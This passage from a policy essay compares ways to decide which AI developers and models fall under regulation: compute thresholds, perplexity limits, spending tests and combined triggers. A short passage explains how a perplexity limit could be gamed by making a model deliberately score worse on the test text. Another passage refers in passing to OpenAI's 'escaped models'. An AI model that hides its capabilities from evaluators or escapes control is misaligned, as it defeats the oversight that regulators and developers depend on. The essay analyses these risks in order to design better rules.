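324 models × $7,000 ≈ $2.3 million

A government could run such a test on as many models as Epoch AI found above 10^23 FLOP in 2025 for about $2.3 million. Staff time would probably cost more than that, and tests of biological abilities are harder to automate. Testing closed models also requires the company's cooperation or a legal power to demand access, which the European Commission now has.

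### Perplexity limits

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that the leading companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. The Next Web reported that they suggested perplexity as the measure, following Pachocki's work. Their proposal would cap the abilities of the most advanced models, but a law could use the same measure to decide which models to regulate.

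The losses that OpenAI published for its own code convert to these perplexities (assuming natural logarithms):

| Model | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| The model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 |

A rule might require a safety review before any company trains a model to a perplexity below 2.0 on a standard text. Unlike a compute threshold, this rule would cover a developer that reached that level with unusually little compute. Checking a model's perplexity would also take little compute. For a model with 40 billion active parameters, a test on 10 million tokens takes about 8 × 10^17 operations, or less than an hour on one A100 chip at full speed. Developers already track the loss throughout pre-training, so they would know when a model was nearing the limit.

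Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the idea, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. The nearly equal losses of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 support this. He also warned that a perplexity limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, because that improves a model without using up the allowance.

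Kaplan also objected that the measure is easy to game. Under a limit, companies would benefit from bad scores, and it is much easier to make a model predict a certain kind of text badly than well. For example, a developer could leave similar text out of the training data without making the model much worse at other tasks. A regulator could reduce the problem by keeping the test text secret, varying it widely and measuring the model before post-training, but it would still have to combine the result with tests of what the finished model can do.

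### Regulating the company

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), argue that rules for frontier AI should apply to developers based on characteristics of the company, such as its total yearly spending on compute or on AI research and development, instead of characteristics of its models. The duties would also concern the company's procedures and activities more than the properties of a particular model. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't reject rules for models or uses but would give them less weight.

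This approach fits how the leading companies now work. It would cover a company that spends most of its compute on experiments and then trains a fairly small model, along with the company's unreleased models, the private teacher models it uses for distillation and the agents it runs internally. Accountants can measure spending, and a company usually knows long before a training run whether it will pass $1 billion. If SB 53 had worked this way, we could tell whether OpenAI's escaped models were covered without knowing the company's training totals.

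A threshold based on spending alone would cover some companies for no good reason. A carmaker might spend $1 billion a year on driver-assistance software and never train a general-purpose model. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's framework avoid this by also setting a compute threshold. Because a company must meet both conditions, the size test can only exempt developers above the compute threshold, not add any below it. The table applies the rules to three imaginary developers.

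| Rule | Large company, best model at 8 × 10^25 operations | Start-up with little revenue, $200 million a year in spending, model at 2 × 10^26 | Small laboratory, open-weight model at 7 × 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Not covered | Basic transparency and incident reports | Not covered |
| FRONTIER Act | Not covered | Transparency report with risk assessments, incident reports | Not covered |
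| Anthropic's framework | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Spending above $1 billion a year, no compute test | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Either 10^25 operations or $1 billion a year | Covered | Covered | Not covered |

Anthropic's framework has the lower compute threshold, but it exempts a start-up with a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. Both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act would cover that start-up to some extent. The exemption weakens the claim that the framework would burden small companies. It also means that lowering the threshold and adding a company-size test can leave out models that are covered now.

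A size test's coverage also depends on how it combines revenue and spending. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company must exceed limits on both to count as a large developer, so one that had raised billions of dollars but sold nothing would not qualify. Anthropic's framework would cover that company based on its spending alone.

One feature of Anthropic's framework comes close to what Ball and Ramakrishnan want. Once a company is covered, its half-yearly risk reports must address all the models it offers to the public, including those below 10^25, and any substantially riskier models it uses internally. Compute helps decide which companies are covered, but a covered company can't avoid scrutiny of a particular model by training it with less compute.

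None of the rules in the table covers the small laboratory. A rule based on company size also can't cover most people who modify an open-weight model.

### Several triggers together

A law can use different triggers for different duties. Developers whose models cross a compute threshold could have to give notice and run a standard set of tests. High spending could trigger company-wide duties, such as security, internal monitoring and incident reports for every model the company runs. A bad test result could trigger the heaviest duties, regardless of who trained the model or how much compute they used. Biological models would need a separate threshold, like the one in Biden's order.

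The EU comes closest to this arrangement because it combines a compute presumption with designation. Under Anthropic's framework, a government agency would also review the criteria every year, with advice from industry, researchers and civil society. The agency could then change the mix of triggers as well as the number, which the FRONTIER Act doesn't allow.

Singer and colleagues say lawmakers face an evidence dilemma, because acting early may lock in a bad policy and waiting may let serious harm happen first. They propose making companies disclose how they manage risk and letting public bodies verify it, so that better evidence can shape later rules. But if only models above 10^26 operations produce reports, regulators can't learn from those reports what smaller models can do or whether the threshold is too high.

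Adding triggers also adds false alarms and paperwork, so the duties attached to the broadest trigger have to be light. Compute works well as the broadest trigger because, as Heim and Koessler argued, it is easy to calculate and known before training begins. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, its developer then only has to file a notice and do some testing. Catching a dangerous model below the threshold still requires a regulator with the power and staff to test it.
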